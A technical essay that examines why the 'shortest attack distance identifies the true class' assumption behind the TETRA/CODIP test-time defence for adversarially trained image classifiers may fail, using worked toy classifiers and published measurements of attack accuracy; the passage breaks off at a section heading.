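# Why the shortest attack distance might identify the true class: assumptions behind distance-based test-time classification

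## The rule and what it assumes

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "frog". Most current ones are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants come from training on labelled examples. The network receives the picture as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, each colour picture is 32 by 32 pixels, which makes a list of 3,072 values between 0 and 1. The network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and returns the class with the highest one. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. People treat the number for a class as the network's confidence in it, though the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that it is a reliable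 probability.

A list of 3,072 numbers is also a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (Cao and Gong, 2017) describes a classifier as a boundary that divides this space into class regions. The decision region of "cat" is the set of all inputs that the classifier labels "cat". It contains many points that no camera would produce, because the network labels every point, including static.

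Distances in this space depend on the norm, the formula that turns a list of pixel changes into a single size. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, regardless of how many others change. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that turning one greyscale pixel from fully on to fully off has size 1 in both norms. The two sizes can differ greatly when a small change is spread over many values. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, about three percent of the brightness range, gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.03 and an ℓ2 size of 1.74.

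### Attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial attack alters an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. People, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes, still recognise the altered image as a member of its original class. In a targeted attack the adversary also picks the wrong label. Write C(x) for the label that the classifier gives to image x, and t for the label that the adversary wants. The ideal targeted attack solves this problem:

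minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) = t, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

Here δ is the change and ‖δ‖ is its size. This problem is hard to solve exactly for a large network, so practical attacks search for an approximate solution. At each step, they compute the gradient, which lists how fast the network's error with respect to class t changes with each pixel value, and shift the image a little in the direction that reduces the error. The search ends at an image that the network labels t, but not necessarily at the nearest one. The attack distance, which is the size of the change the attack made, is therefore only an upper bound on the size of the smallest change that would work.

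Without a limit, the adversary could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) therefore begins by fixing a set of allowed changes to each image. This set usually includes every change up to some size ε, the perturbation budget, in a stated norm. A budget of 8/255 in ℓ∞ lets the adversary change every value in the image by up to 8/255.

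Their paper also gave adversarial training its standard form, which is to choose the network's constants θ so as to minimise the average, over training images x with correct labels y, of

max L(θ, x + δ, y), taken over all allowed changes δ.

L is the loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label little confidence. An attack handles the inner maximum by searching for the worst allowed change to each training image, and ordinary training on the altered images, with their correct labels, handles the outer minimum. If the worst-case loss at an image is close to zero, no allowed change can make the network mislabel that image. This guarantee covers only the images where training got the worst-case loss that low. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 46% of test images correctly under their strongest attacks, and NIST reports that the method usually also lowers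 accuracy on unaltered images. Test-time defences try to correct some of the remaining errors under attack by changing how a trained network makes its prediction, without retraining it.

### The shortest-distance rule

One such defence is TETRA, which Blau, Ganz and colleagues (2023) presented at a workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference in *Classifier Robustness Enhancement via Test-Time Transformation*. Given an image that an adversary may have altered, TETRA runs a targeted attack from it toward every class in the data set, measures how far each attack moved the image, and chooses the class with the smallest distance. The paper explicitly bases this choice on "the assumption that the shortest distance relates to the true class". In 2025, Blau, Ganz and colleagues presented the method under the name CODIP in a longer paper, *Class-Conditioned Transformation for Enhanced Robust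 Image Classification*. That paper assumes that the input "needs to cross a shorter distance to turn into the true class".

To see the motivation for the rule, suppose an adversary makes a tiny change to a photograph of a cat so that the network labels it "dog". The picture still looks like a cat to a person, so another tiny change should be enough to restore the label "cat". Getting the label "frog" should take a large change, because the picture has no frog in it and the attack would have to add one.

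There is little reason to expect that last step to hold for an ordinary network, where attacks reach wrong labels without adding anything recognisable to the picture. Blau and colleagues therefore apply the rule to adversarially trained networks, which tend to have perceptually aligned gradients. Following such a network's gradient toward "frog" gradually changes the picture in ways that people recognise as froglike.

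The frog makes a comfortable example. The awkward class is "dog", the label that the adversary has already obtained.

### Why the literal rule is empty

Take the rule at its word and let the distance to a class be the smallest change that makes the classifier output that class:

d(x, c) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which C(x + δ) = c.

If c is the label that the classifier already gives to x, then δ = 0 satisfies the condition and the distance is zero. Every other class requires some change to x, so its distance is positive (leaving aside inputs that lie exactly on a boundary). The class with the smallest distance is therefore always the one that the classifier already predicted.

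For every network, norm and input, attacked or not, the rule returns the label the network already gives, because the distance to that label is zero. If an adversary has made the network label a cat "dog", the rule also returns "dog". Its robust accuracy therefore equals that of the undefended network, but it requires one targeted attack per class. Carlini and Wagner also note that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an adversary who is free to choose the easiest wrong label doesn't need to change the input in the other 20% of cases, because the classifier is already wrong.

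Leaving the predicted class out of the comparison would make the rule wrong on every clean image that the network labels correctly, because it would discard the correct label. It might well give the right answer on the attacked cat, since it removes "dog" and "cat" may have the next shortest distance. But the defender does not know which images an adversary has changed, and so cannot exclude the predicted class only on those.

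A distance-based rule can disagree with the classifier only if it measures the distance to a stricter target than the decision region. CODIP does this implicitly. Its attack minimizes the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the network's confidence in the target class. The cross-entropy is still above zero at a confidence of 0.6 or 0.9, so the attack continues after it enters the decision region, and even the class the network already predicts gets a distance above zero.

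The target can be described more cleanly as a confident set. For a threshold τ, say 0.9, the confident set K(c) of class c contains every input for which the network's confidence in c exceeds τ. If τ is at least one half, confidence cannot exceed it for two classes at once, so the confident sets do not overlap and each lies inside its own decision region. The useful rule is then to choose the class whose confident set is nearest. This idealises the published method, since CODIP has no explicit threshold and takes a fixed number of steps, but it is precise enough to reason about.

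The threshold can also be a lead in logits, as with the setting k in Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack. At k = 0, the target class's logit only has to equal the highest of the other logits. At higher values, it has to exceed that logit by k. With two classes, a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a lead of about 2.2. With ten classes, a lead of about 4.4 over every other class guarantees that confidence.

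Under this definition, the zero-distance problem remains for inputs inside a confident set. If the attacked cat image already has a confidence of 0.95 in "dog" and the threshold τ is 0.9, the distance to "dog" is zero and the rule returns "dog" again. Distance measured this way can therefore change the label only of inputs that lie in no confident set. Raising τ leaves fewer attacked images inside a confident set, but it also shrinks every confident set, including the true class's, so the distance to "cat" can only increase.

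### Three claims in one assumption

Write x for the clean image, x′ for the attacked one and y for the true class. "The shortest distance relates to the true class" then bundles together three separate claims:

1. The attacked image is near its clean original: ‖x′ − x‖ is small.
2. The true class's confident set is near the clean original: the distance from x to K(y) is small.
3. No other class's confident set is nearer to the attacked image: the distance from x′ to K(y) is smaller than the distance from x′ to K(c) for every wrong class c.

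The attack budget keeps the attacked image close to its original in the norm that defines the budget, but the image may not be close in the norm the rule uses to measure distance. Blau and colleagues measure distance in ℓ2 and test against both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, their smaller ℓ2 budget is 0.5, while an attack that uses its full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on every value moves the image by 1.74 in ℓ2, about three and a half times as far. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs given to the network at 224 by 224 pixels, the smaller ℓ2 budget is 3.0, while an attack that uses its full ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on every value moves the image by about 6.1 in ℓ2.

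Whether the true class's confident set, K(y), is near the clean image depends on the network and the image, not on the adversary. If the network labels the clean image correctly with confidence above τ, the distance is zero and the claim holds trivially. For other images, of which there can be many, whether it holds is an open question. One adversarially trained network that Blau and colleagues use for CIFAR-100, a dataset with a hundred classes, labels 62.4% of clean test images correctly. The other 37.6% are outside the true class's decision region even before an attack. K(y) may still be close to them, but the definitions don't guarantee it.

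Some older evidence suggests that the true class stays close to attacked images. Cao took an ordinary network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and used one of Carlini and Wagner's attacks to make it misclassify an image of a 0 as each of the other nine digits. He then sampled 10,000 points from a small hypercube around each attacked image, and the network labelled most of those points 0. He used this result to build a defence that labels an input by majority vote over the points around it. Targeted versions of Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time against this defence on MNIST, compared with 100% against the undefended network.

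This gives the distance rule only limited support. At its default setting, that attack looks for the smallest change that flips the label, so its images end up just over the boundary from the true class's region. When Cao let the adversary double the added noise, the best success rate against the vote reached 64%. The vote also depends on how much of the surrounding volume each class fills, while the distance rule depends only on the single nearest point. A thin region labeled "dog" next to the attacked image would hardly affect the vote, but it could determine the shortest distance on its own.

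If the first two claims hold, the attacked image is close to K(y), the true class's confident set. The distance between them is at most the distance from the attacked image to the clean image plus the distance from the clean image to K(y). But the rule compares distances to all ten classes on CIFAR-10, and these two claims don't imply that the other nine are longer.

A successful attack proves that one wrong class is close, because a small perturbation was enough to move the cat image into the "dog" region. The rule recovers "cat" only if the attacked image is closer to a confident "cat" classification, back across the boundary, than to a confident "dog" one. The adversary chooses where the attacked image lies, so one who knows the rule can look for a point where this comparison favors "dog". This is an adaptive attack, one designed against the whole defended system.

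The rule therefore depends mostly on the claim about the other classes, which the motivating story supports least. Blau and colleagues expect that moving an image toward a wrong class "would lead to significant semantic changes". This is true of what people see, but adversarial attacks show that it is false for an undefended network. Carlini and Wagner could make one ImageNet network misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Adversarial training is supposed to fix this, and perceptually aligned gradients suggest that it has at least partly done so. But these gradients are evidence about direction. If following the gradient toward "frog" adds frog features to an image, "frog" is plausibly far away, but the gradient doesn't measure that distance, let alone the shorter and more important distance to "dog".

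## Small classifiers where the distances can be worked out

School algebra is enough to calculate the distance to every confident set when a classifier has one or two input values and a simple formula for its scores. These toy classifiers show what makes the shortest-distance rule work or fail, but not how often it works on photographs.

### The gap the rule needs

One condition applies to every classifier, large or small. Write D(x, c) for the distance from an input x to the nearest point of K(c), the confident set of class c. The clean image x has true class y, and an adversary moves it by at most ε, to x′. By the triangle inequality, a detour is never shorter than the direct route. That gives two bounds:

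1. D(x′, y) ≤ D(x, y) + ε, because one way to reach K(y) from x′ is to go back to x and continue from there.
2. D(x′, c) ≥ D(x, c) − ε, because otherwise the route from x through x′ to K(c) would be shorter than the shortest route.

Together they give

D(x′, c) − D(x′, y) ≥ D(x, c) − D(x, y) − 2ε.

The rule returns y when the left side is positive for every wrong class c. It is therefore right against every attack of size at most ε if, at the clean image,

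D(x, c) − D(x, y) > 2ε for every wrong class c.

The budget counts twice because a single change can move the image both closer to the confident set of a wrong class and farther from the confident set of the true class.

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, prove the same bound for a classifier that stores points called prototypes for each class and gives an input the label of the nearest one. The smallest change that can make a correct label wrong is at least half the difference between the input's distance to the nearest wrong-class prototype and its distance to the nearest right-class one. The proof needs only the triangle inequality, so a whole confident set can replace the prototypes of a class. In effect, the distance rule turns a network into a nearest prototype classifier whose prototypes are all the inputs on which the network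 is confident.

If the network is confident in the true class at the clean image, D(x, y) is zero, and the rule's guarantee requires every other confident set to be more than 2ε away. Adversarial training aims to keep every wrong decision region more than ε away. Neither property implies the other. Suppose a "dog" region begins 0.8ε from a cat photograph, but the network becomes confident in "dog" only at 3ε. An adversary can then fool the network but not the rule. If the "dog" region begins at 1.1ε and the network becomes confident in it at 1.2ε, the network is safe on its own, but the rule has no guarantee.

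The attack and the rule must also use the same norm. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 gap must exceed 1.0 for an ℓ2 attack budget of 0.5, but about 3.5 for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since an adversary can't always move the input directly toward one set and directly away from another at the same time. If a right-class prototype is 3 units from the clean input and a wrong-class prototype is 4 units from it in a perpendicular direction, the prototypes are 5 units apart. Half the gap between the input's distances to them is 0.5. In ℓ2, the boundary between two prototypes is the plane midway between them, and the exact formula that Voráček and Hein use for the distance to it gives (4² − 3²)/(2 × 5) = 0.7. The two values are equal only when the clean input lies on the line segment between the prototypes.

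Detecting an attack requires weaker assumptions than correcting it. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) propose Counter-Attack, a test-time check that attacks each incoming image and flags it if it finds another label within ε. Distance is symmetric, so if an attacked image is within ε of a clean image with a different label, the clean image is also within ε of the attacked one. If the check's attack always finds the nearest other label, the check will therefore flag every successful adversarial image within the budget, with no condition on gaps. But it doesn't identify the right label, and it also flags clean images near a boundary. Marro and Lombardi would reject flagged images or pass them to a slower, more robust classifier, such as a person.

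### One input value and two classes

Suppose a classifier takes a single input value x and computes a single score g(x). A positive score means class A, and a negative score means class B. The classifier is confident when the absolute value of the score is at least 2. If g is the difference between two logits, this threshold corresponds to a softmax confidence of about 0.88.

The clean input is x = 0, and its true class is A. Up to x = 1, the score is g = 3 − 3x. It falls from 3 at the clean input to 2 at x = 1/3, where A's confident set ends, and reaches zero at the classifier's boundary, x = 1. The rule's result depends on how the score behaves beyond that boundary.

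Suppose the score declines slowly past x = 1, as g = −0.5(x − 1), and so doesn't reach −2 until x = 5. A's confident set then ends at 1/3 and B's begins at 5, so the rule switches from A to B at the midpoint, 2.67. If an adversary moves the input to 2, the classifier labels it B, but the rule still returns A because A's confident set is 1.67 away and B's is 3 away.

Now let the score fall steeply instead, as g = −10(x − 1). B's confident set begins at 1.2, and the midpoint is 0.77. At x = 0.8 the classifier is still right, with a score of 0.6, but the distances are 0.47 to A and 0.40 to B, so the rule wrongly returns B.

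The 2ε condition guarantees a correct answer for attacks smaller than 2.5 in the gentle version and smaller than 0.6 in the steep version. In both versions, the rule stays correct for slightly larger attacks because the first third of a unit of any move stays inside A's confident set, where the distance to A doesn't grow.

The two cases follow one formula. Let the classifier's boundary be at m, let the score have slope s_A on A's side and s_B on B's side (both taken as positive numbers), and let t be the confidence threshold. The confident sets begin at m − t/s_A and m + t/s_B, so the rule's boundary is at

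m + (t/2)(1/s_B − 1/s_A).

The boundary moves into the region of the class whose score rises more slowly. If both scores rise at the same rate, it does not move. Raising the threshold increases the shift, and setting it to zero restores the original classifier, consistent with the zero-distance argument.

Such a shift helps A at B's expense. In the gentle version, the classifier correctly labels a clean input of class B at x = 2, but the rule mislabels it. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on where the real images are. If A's clean images are all near 0 and B's all near 6, the classifier tolerates attacks of size 1 on A and 5 on B, while the rule tolerates 2.67 and 3.33, so an adversary who can choose the weaker class needs a much larger change. Even the steep version helps if B's clean images are near 1.5, because their tolerance rises from 0.5 to 0.73 while A's falls from 1 to 0.77.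 Placing the boundary midway between the confident sets is sensible to the extent that those sets mark where the images of each class lie.

Kinked scores like these occur naturally in networks built from weighted sums and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such networks are piecewise linear. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a network divides its input space into convex pieces and applies one linear formula, plus a constant, on each. The gentle score is 3 − 3x + 2.5·ReLU(x − 1), and the steep one replaces 2.5 with −7.

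A wrong class can also occupy a pocket inside the true class's region. The score g = |3x − 4| − 1 again starts at 3 and falls with slope 3, but it rises again after reaching −1, leaving a pocket of B between x = 1 and x = 1.67. No input in the pocket is confidently B, and none is more than 1 unit from a confident A. If B's confident inputs elsewhere are all farther away than that, the rule relabels the whole pocket as A, as it is meant to. With g = |3x − 6| − 3, the pocket runs from 1 to 3 and the score falls to −3, so the pocket has a confident core between 1.67 and 2.33. The midpoints between the confident sets are 1 and 3, the same as the pocket's edges, so the rule still labels the pocket B. The result here depends on how confident the network becomes inside the pocket, and the network can be as confident in a narrow pocket as in a wide one.

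### Two-class linear models

In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, g(x) = w·x + b. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) starts from linear models because their distances have an exact formula. The ℓ2 distance from x to the boundary is |g(x)|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. For ℓ∞ distances, the sum of the absolute weights takes the place of ‖w‖.

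With the same confidence threshold t for both classes, the rule can never change such a model's label. If the score g lies between −t and t, the distance to A's confident set is (t − g)/‖w‖ and the distance to B's is (t + g)/‖w‖. A's set is nearer exactly when g is positive, which is also when the classifier returns A. If g is outside that range, the input is in the predicted class's confident set, at distance zero, and the other set is farther away. The size of the weights cancels out of the comparison, so the result also holds for the other norms. Giving A and B different thresholds would change labels, but only in the way that adding a constant to the score would.

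The proof assumes that every input value can move freely in both directions, but pixels have a limited range. Take two pixels limited to values between 0 and 1, the score g = x1 + 3·x2 − 3.4 and a confidence threshold of 0.4. At (0.5, 1) the score is 0.1 and the classifier returns A. Becoming confident in A requires another 0.3. Raising x2 would be more efficient because it has the larger weight, but x2 is already at its maximum, so x1 has to rise by the full 0.3. Becoming confident in B requires a drop of 0.5, and since both pixels can go down, the distance is only 0.5/√10, or about 0.16. This is shorter than 0.3, so the rule returns B. Voráček and Hein find that their classifiers' certified distances improve when the calculation takes the pixel range into account, which is the same effect.

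### A third class

With three classes, the rule can disagree with a linear model even when the inputs are unlimited. Let the logits be

z_A = x1, z_B = 0, z_C = 0.5·x2 − 0.2,

and let the confident set of a class contain the inputs where its logit leads each of the others by at least 1. At the input (−0.1, 0) the logits are −0.1, 0 and −0.2, so the classifier returns B.

To become confidently A, the input only has to move to x1 = 1, a distance of 1.10, where A's logit is one above B's and 1.2 above C's. B's logit never changes, so to become confidently B, the input has to move until A's and C's logits both drop to −1. This takes a move of 0.9 in x1 and 1.6 in x2. The moves are at right angles, so the total distance is √(0.9² + 1.6²) = 1.84. To become confidently C, the input has to reach x2 = 2.4, a distance of 2.40. The distance to A is the shortest, so the rule returns A.

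C has the lowest logit and the longest distance, but its presence changes which of the other two classes the rule picks. Without C, B is 0.90 away and the rule agrees with the classifier. Making C's logit more sensitive to x2 changes the rule's answer again. If z_C = 5·x2 − 0.2, C's confident set is only 0.24 away. This change doesn't affect the logits at the input, because x2 is zero there.

| Third class | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | The rule returns |
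|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.10 | 0.90 | – | B |
| z_C = 0.5·x2 − 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.84 | 2.40 | A |
| z_C = 5·x2 − 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.91 | 0.24 | C |

Returning A in the middle row is a correction only if the true label is A, and the geometry does not determine the true label. The rule recovers the correct label if an adversary has moved an image of A just over the boundary, but it introduces an error if the input is an unaltered image of B.

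The error would also be stable. The gap between the two shortest distances in that row is 0.74, so by the 2ε argument no move smaller than about 0.37 can change the rule's answer, while a move of 0.1 changes the classifier's own answer. A defender who took stability as a sign of correctness would trust the rule here whichever label was true.

### The nearest class and the runner-up

DeepFool's formula extends to many classes. If a linear model labels an input ℓ, the distance at which class k draws level with ℓ is

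(z_ℓ − z_k)/‖w_k − w_ℓ‖,

the gap between the logits divided by the length of the difference between the weight vectors. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, describe the top of the fraction as a distance to cover and the bottom as the speed of covering it. The class with the smallest ratio is the nearest other label. For the remaining classes the ratio is only a lower bound, because some other class may still be ahead when k overtakes ℓ. To require a lead of M, add M to the top of the fraction. In the three-class example with M = 1, this gives the 1.10 for A and the 2.40 for C exactly. For B the relevant quantity is its lead over each rival, and the longer of the two resulting distances, 1.6, falls short of the true 1.84 because B has to beat both at once.

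The class with the second-highest logit need not be the nearest, because distance depends on how fast the logit gap closes as well as on its size. In the bottom row of the table, A has the second-highest logit and ties with B after a move of 0.1, while C has the lowest logit but ties with B after a move of 0.04.

The same thing happens in large networks. AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks for testing defences, aims its targeted attacks at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, although ImageNet has a thousand classes. MALT, a method by Melamed and colleagues, instead takes the hundred classes with the highest logits, reorders them by the ratio above with the network's gradients in place of the weights, and attacks the first nine. On two ImageNet photographs where AutoAttack had failed, MALT succeeded by targeting the classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit.

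Such cases are rare. On nine adversarially robust networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, MALT lowered the measured robust accuracy by at most 0.07 percentage points compared with AutoAttack. But AutoAttack tries nine targets and several other attacks, so that figure doesn't measure how often the runner-up is also the nearest class. More of the successful attacks came from the first class on the list when MALT ordered it than when the classes were ordered by logit. This is a reason for a defence that ranks classes by distance to measure the distance to every class, or at least not to save time by measuring only those with high logits.

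A linear formula is accurate on a nonlinear network only where the gradient stays nearly constant. Melamed and colleagues measured how much the gradient changed between test images and the edge of the usual ℓ∞ budgets. It hardly changed in random directions. In adversarial directions, each small step changed it slightly, and the changes added up to a larger one. The formula is therefore fairly reliable within about one budget of an image. However, the 2ε condition concerns confident sets more than two budgets away from a confidently classified clean image, and the experiment doesn't support using the formula at that distance.

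### How well attacks measure distance

On a real network, the defender has only attack distances, which are upper bounds on the true distances. The rule compares several of these bounds, so errors that would be harmless in a single measurement can change the result. Suppose the true distances from an attacked image are 1.0 to "cat" and 1.2 to "dog". If the attack overshoots by 30% toward "cat" and by 5% toward "dog", the measured distances are 1.30 and 1.26, and the rule returns "dog" instead of "cat". Overshooting by 30% toward both would not change the order.

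If the attack never overestimates a distance by more than a fraction r, the true class stays in front whenever every wrong class is more than 1 + r times as far away. Combining this with the two bounds from the triangle inequality gives a stricter version of the 2ε condition:

D(x, c) − (1 + r)·D(x, y) > (2 + r)ε for every wrong class c.

A useful value for r would have to come from comparing attacks with exact distances, which take a lot of computation. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether a targeted attack on a ReLU network can succeed within a given distance is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) explains that, within one linear piece of the network, finding the smallest ℓ2 change that reaches a given class is a standard optimisation problem with an efficient solution. But the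 number of pieces grows exponentially with the network's depth, and the smallest change could be in any of them.

Marro and Lombardi made the most extensive of these comparisons, with encouraging results. They trained small networks, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters each, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, some of them adversarially. For about 2,250 images per data set, they compared the shortest ℓ∞ distance found by a pool of seven simple and advanced attacks with the result of an exact solver. The pool overestimated the distance by an average of 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. The errors were also regular enough that a linear formula predicted the exact distance from the measured one with R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The researchers point out that a constant 10% overestimate would be as good as an exact answer for many purposes, because a defender could correct for it.

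That result doesn't apply directly to the distance rule. The attacks could end at any wrong label, so each image produced only one distance, and the experiment didn't test whether attacks rank the classes correctly. The attacks also stopped at the decision boundary, before reaching any confident set. The small CIFAR-10 networks labelled only 32% to 56% of clean images correctly. Marro and Lombardi also left out the cases where the solver couldn't establish the exact minimum distance (12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10), and attacks may well struggle on those cases too.

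Averages can also hide large errors on individual images. Croce and Hein computed exact ℓ2 distances for 50 MNIST images on two networks, one with a single hidden layer of 50 units and the other with a second hidden layer of 15 units added. They then divided each attack's distance by the exact distance.

| Attack | One hidden layer: mean ratio | One hidden layer: largest | Two hidden layers: mean ratio | Two hidden layers: largest |
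|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.03 | 1.45 | 1.07 | 1.45 |
| DeepFool | 1.12 | 1.61 | 1.14 | 1.60 |
| L-BFGS | 1.27 | 2.29 | 1.02 | 1.35 |

Even where the mean was close to 1, about 30% of the images had a significant error. L-BFGS, an older attack that uses a general-purpose optimiser, had the worst average of the three on one network and the best on the other. In the three-class example above, B is 1.67 times as far away as A, so overestimating only A's distance by a factor of 1.45 would not change the rule's answer, but a factor of 2.29 would reverse it. Croce and Hein's own attack, which searches linear pieces near the image, found the exact minimum for all 50 images, though only on these two tiny networks.

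The earlier *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples (2017)* comes closer to what the rule does, because it measures a distance to each class. It attacks ten MNIST images toward all nine other digits, using Carlini and Wagner's attack on one ordinary and one adversarially trained network. It then uses Reluplex, an exact solver, to search for the smallest change that reaches the same digit, although Reluplex ran out of time on some of the 90 cases. The paper compares average distances, which do not show whether the attack and the solver rank the nine digits in the same order for any single image.

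Errors can also depend on the distance itself. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming (2017)* compares an exact solver with PGD, the step-by-step attack that Mądry and colleagues use in adversarial training. PGD nearly always succeeded when the smallest sufficient change was tiny, and missed many more cases as that change approached the budget. PGD also did worse on networks trained for larger budgets when the true distance was the same, so its errors don't depend on distance alone. If they grew only with distance, they would help the rule by making far classes look even farther away. But PGD's success depends on whether its starting point leads downhill to a solution, and that can differ between two equally distant classes.

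Adversarially trained networks, the ones for which Blau and colleagues intend the rule, are also where attacks disagree most. *PDPGD* (2021) introduces an attack and compares it with older ones on the same MNIST networks. The average ℓ2 distances to a wrong label were:

| Training | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner | The new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 1.13 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| adversarial, ℓ2 | 3.08 | 2.34 | 2.18 |
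| adversarial, ℓ∞ | 5.03 | 2.08 | 1.06 |

On the ordinary network, the choice of attack hardly changes the average distance. On the network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, DeepFool's average is nearly five times the new attack's, and Carlini and Wagner's is about twice the new attack's. The true distances are at most those in the last column. If such errors differ between classes, a factor of two is enough to change most rankings.

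*Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) uses a weak, single-step attack to bound the distance to the boundary. The attack was much less effective in networks trained well past their best test performance, because the gradient away from the boundary often shrank to almost nothing, and sometimes rounded to exactly zero. The attack's loss measures how well the network fits the starting point's own label, so it flattens out when the network is very sure of that label. A targeted attack toward a different class uses a loss that is still large there, which avoids this problem, but it can still fail if the network's logits barely respond to the input.

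For networks of practical size, the exact shortest distance is not available to check attacks against. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) substitutes the shortest distance found by any of 102 attack implementations, which is only an upper bound on the true one, and scores each implementation by how close it comes over the whole range of budgets. Very few come close on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks tested. The distance rule needs attacks that look for the smallest change that works, but some attacks instead aim to do as much damage as possible within a fixed budget. Many implementations return the last altered image they tried, even if an earlier one was closer. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors in five places and significantly different results from different implementations of the same attack. A defender who replaced one software library with another could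 therefore change the rule's labels without changing the network.

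## CODIP: transforming an image toward every class

CODIP, first published as TETRA, measures distance with its own attack, which balances the size of the change to the image against the network's confidence in the target class. Because the attack doesn't look for the smallest change that produces a given label, the size of the change it finds is hard to interpret as a distance.

### The algorithm

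Let x be the input image, clean or attacked, and let T be a change to it. For each class i, Blau and colleagues search for the T that minimises

L(x + T, i) + γ‖T‖².

Here L is the cross-entropy toward class i, ‖T‖ is the ℓ2 size of the change, and γ is a constant that they tune once for each network. The search for one class runs like this:

1. Start with T = 0.
2. Compute the gradient G of the whole expression with respect to T.
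3. Move T a distance α against the gradient, to T − αG/‖G‖.
4. Clip the image x + T so that every pixel value stays between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until T has moved 30 times, then record ‖T‖.

After searching toward every class, CODIP returns the one with the smallest recorded ‖T‖. It does not check whether the network gives the transformed image the label i, so it compares classes that the search never reached in the same way as those it reached easily.

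Dividing by ‖G‖ gives every move the same length. Blau and colleagues explain that the search could otherwise stall where the gradient is tiny. As a side effect, the search moves by a full α even where the loss is flat, including when the network is already certain of class i.

The penalty γ‖T‖² keeps the transformed image close to the input. Without it, a search toward "cat" could turn one cat into a different cat, and the distance to the true class would be long too. Blau and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a lorikeet. An ordinary targeted attack has to change the picture considerably to get the label "toucan", while theirs alters the wing slightly, so that it faintly resembles a toucan.

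Such pictures require perceptually aligned gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) point out in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* that raising a class's score on an ordinary network generally produces just a grainy version of the original image. Adversarial training is not the only way to get aligned gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton also found them in networks that use randomized smoothing, which labels an image by a vote over many noisy copies of it.

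### What the final number measures

At a minimum of L + γ‖T‖², the two terms pull equally hard in opposite directions. Ignoring the clipping, the gradient of the cross-entropy at the endpoint plus 2γT must equal zero, which gives

‖T‖ = ‖∇L(x + T, i)‖ / (2γ).

The recorded size is thus the steepness of the loss at the place where the search ended, divided by a constant. It can be broken down further. Let p be the network's confidence in class i at the endpoint, and let s be the rate at which the log-odds of that class, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise there per unit of movement in the best direction. The gradient of the cross-entropy has size (1 − p)s, so

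‖T‖ = (1 − p)s / (2γ).

A class can get a small number because p is close to one, as the rule assumes, or because s is close to zero, meaning that the network barely responds to attempts to reach the class.

A classifier with one input value shows how badly this can go. Let the logits be z_dog = x, z_cat = −x and z_frog = −3. No value of x makes this classifier return "frog", whose confidence never exceeds 2.4%. At x = 0.5 the confidences are 72% for "dog", 26% for "cat" and 2% for "frog". With γ = 0.1, the minima are:

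| Class | Final x | Final confidence | ‖T‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.28 | 92% | 0.78 |
| cat | −0.92 | 85% | 1.42 |
| frog | 0.09 | 2.4% | 0.41 |

The rule returns "frog", the one class that no input can reach. The search toward "frog" can only make "dog" and "cat" equally likely, which gains almost nothing, so the penalty stops it early. If the input had a second value, starting at zero, that raised the frog logit by 2 per unit, the search toward "frog" would make real progress and end 2.44 away, and "dog" would again have the smallest distance.

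Blau and colleagues value perceptually aligned gradients because they add visible features of the target class. These gradients also help a search toward a wrong class make progress, a benefit the motivating argument omits. This matters more for comparing distances, because moving far from the original image is worthwhile only if the search makes progress.

The formula also shows that CODIP, unlike the idealised rule that compares distances to confident sets, does not require the same confidence for every class. Each transformation ends at the confidence that balances that class's loss against the penalty, so CODIP may compare the distance to an image the classifier rates 92% dog with the distance to one it rates 2% frog.

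### Is the penalty averaged over pixels?

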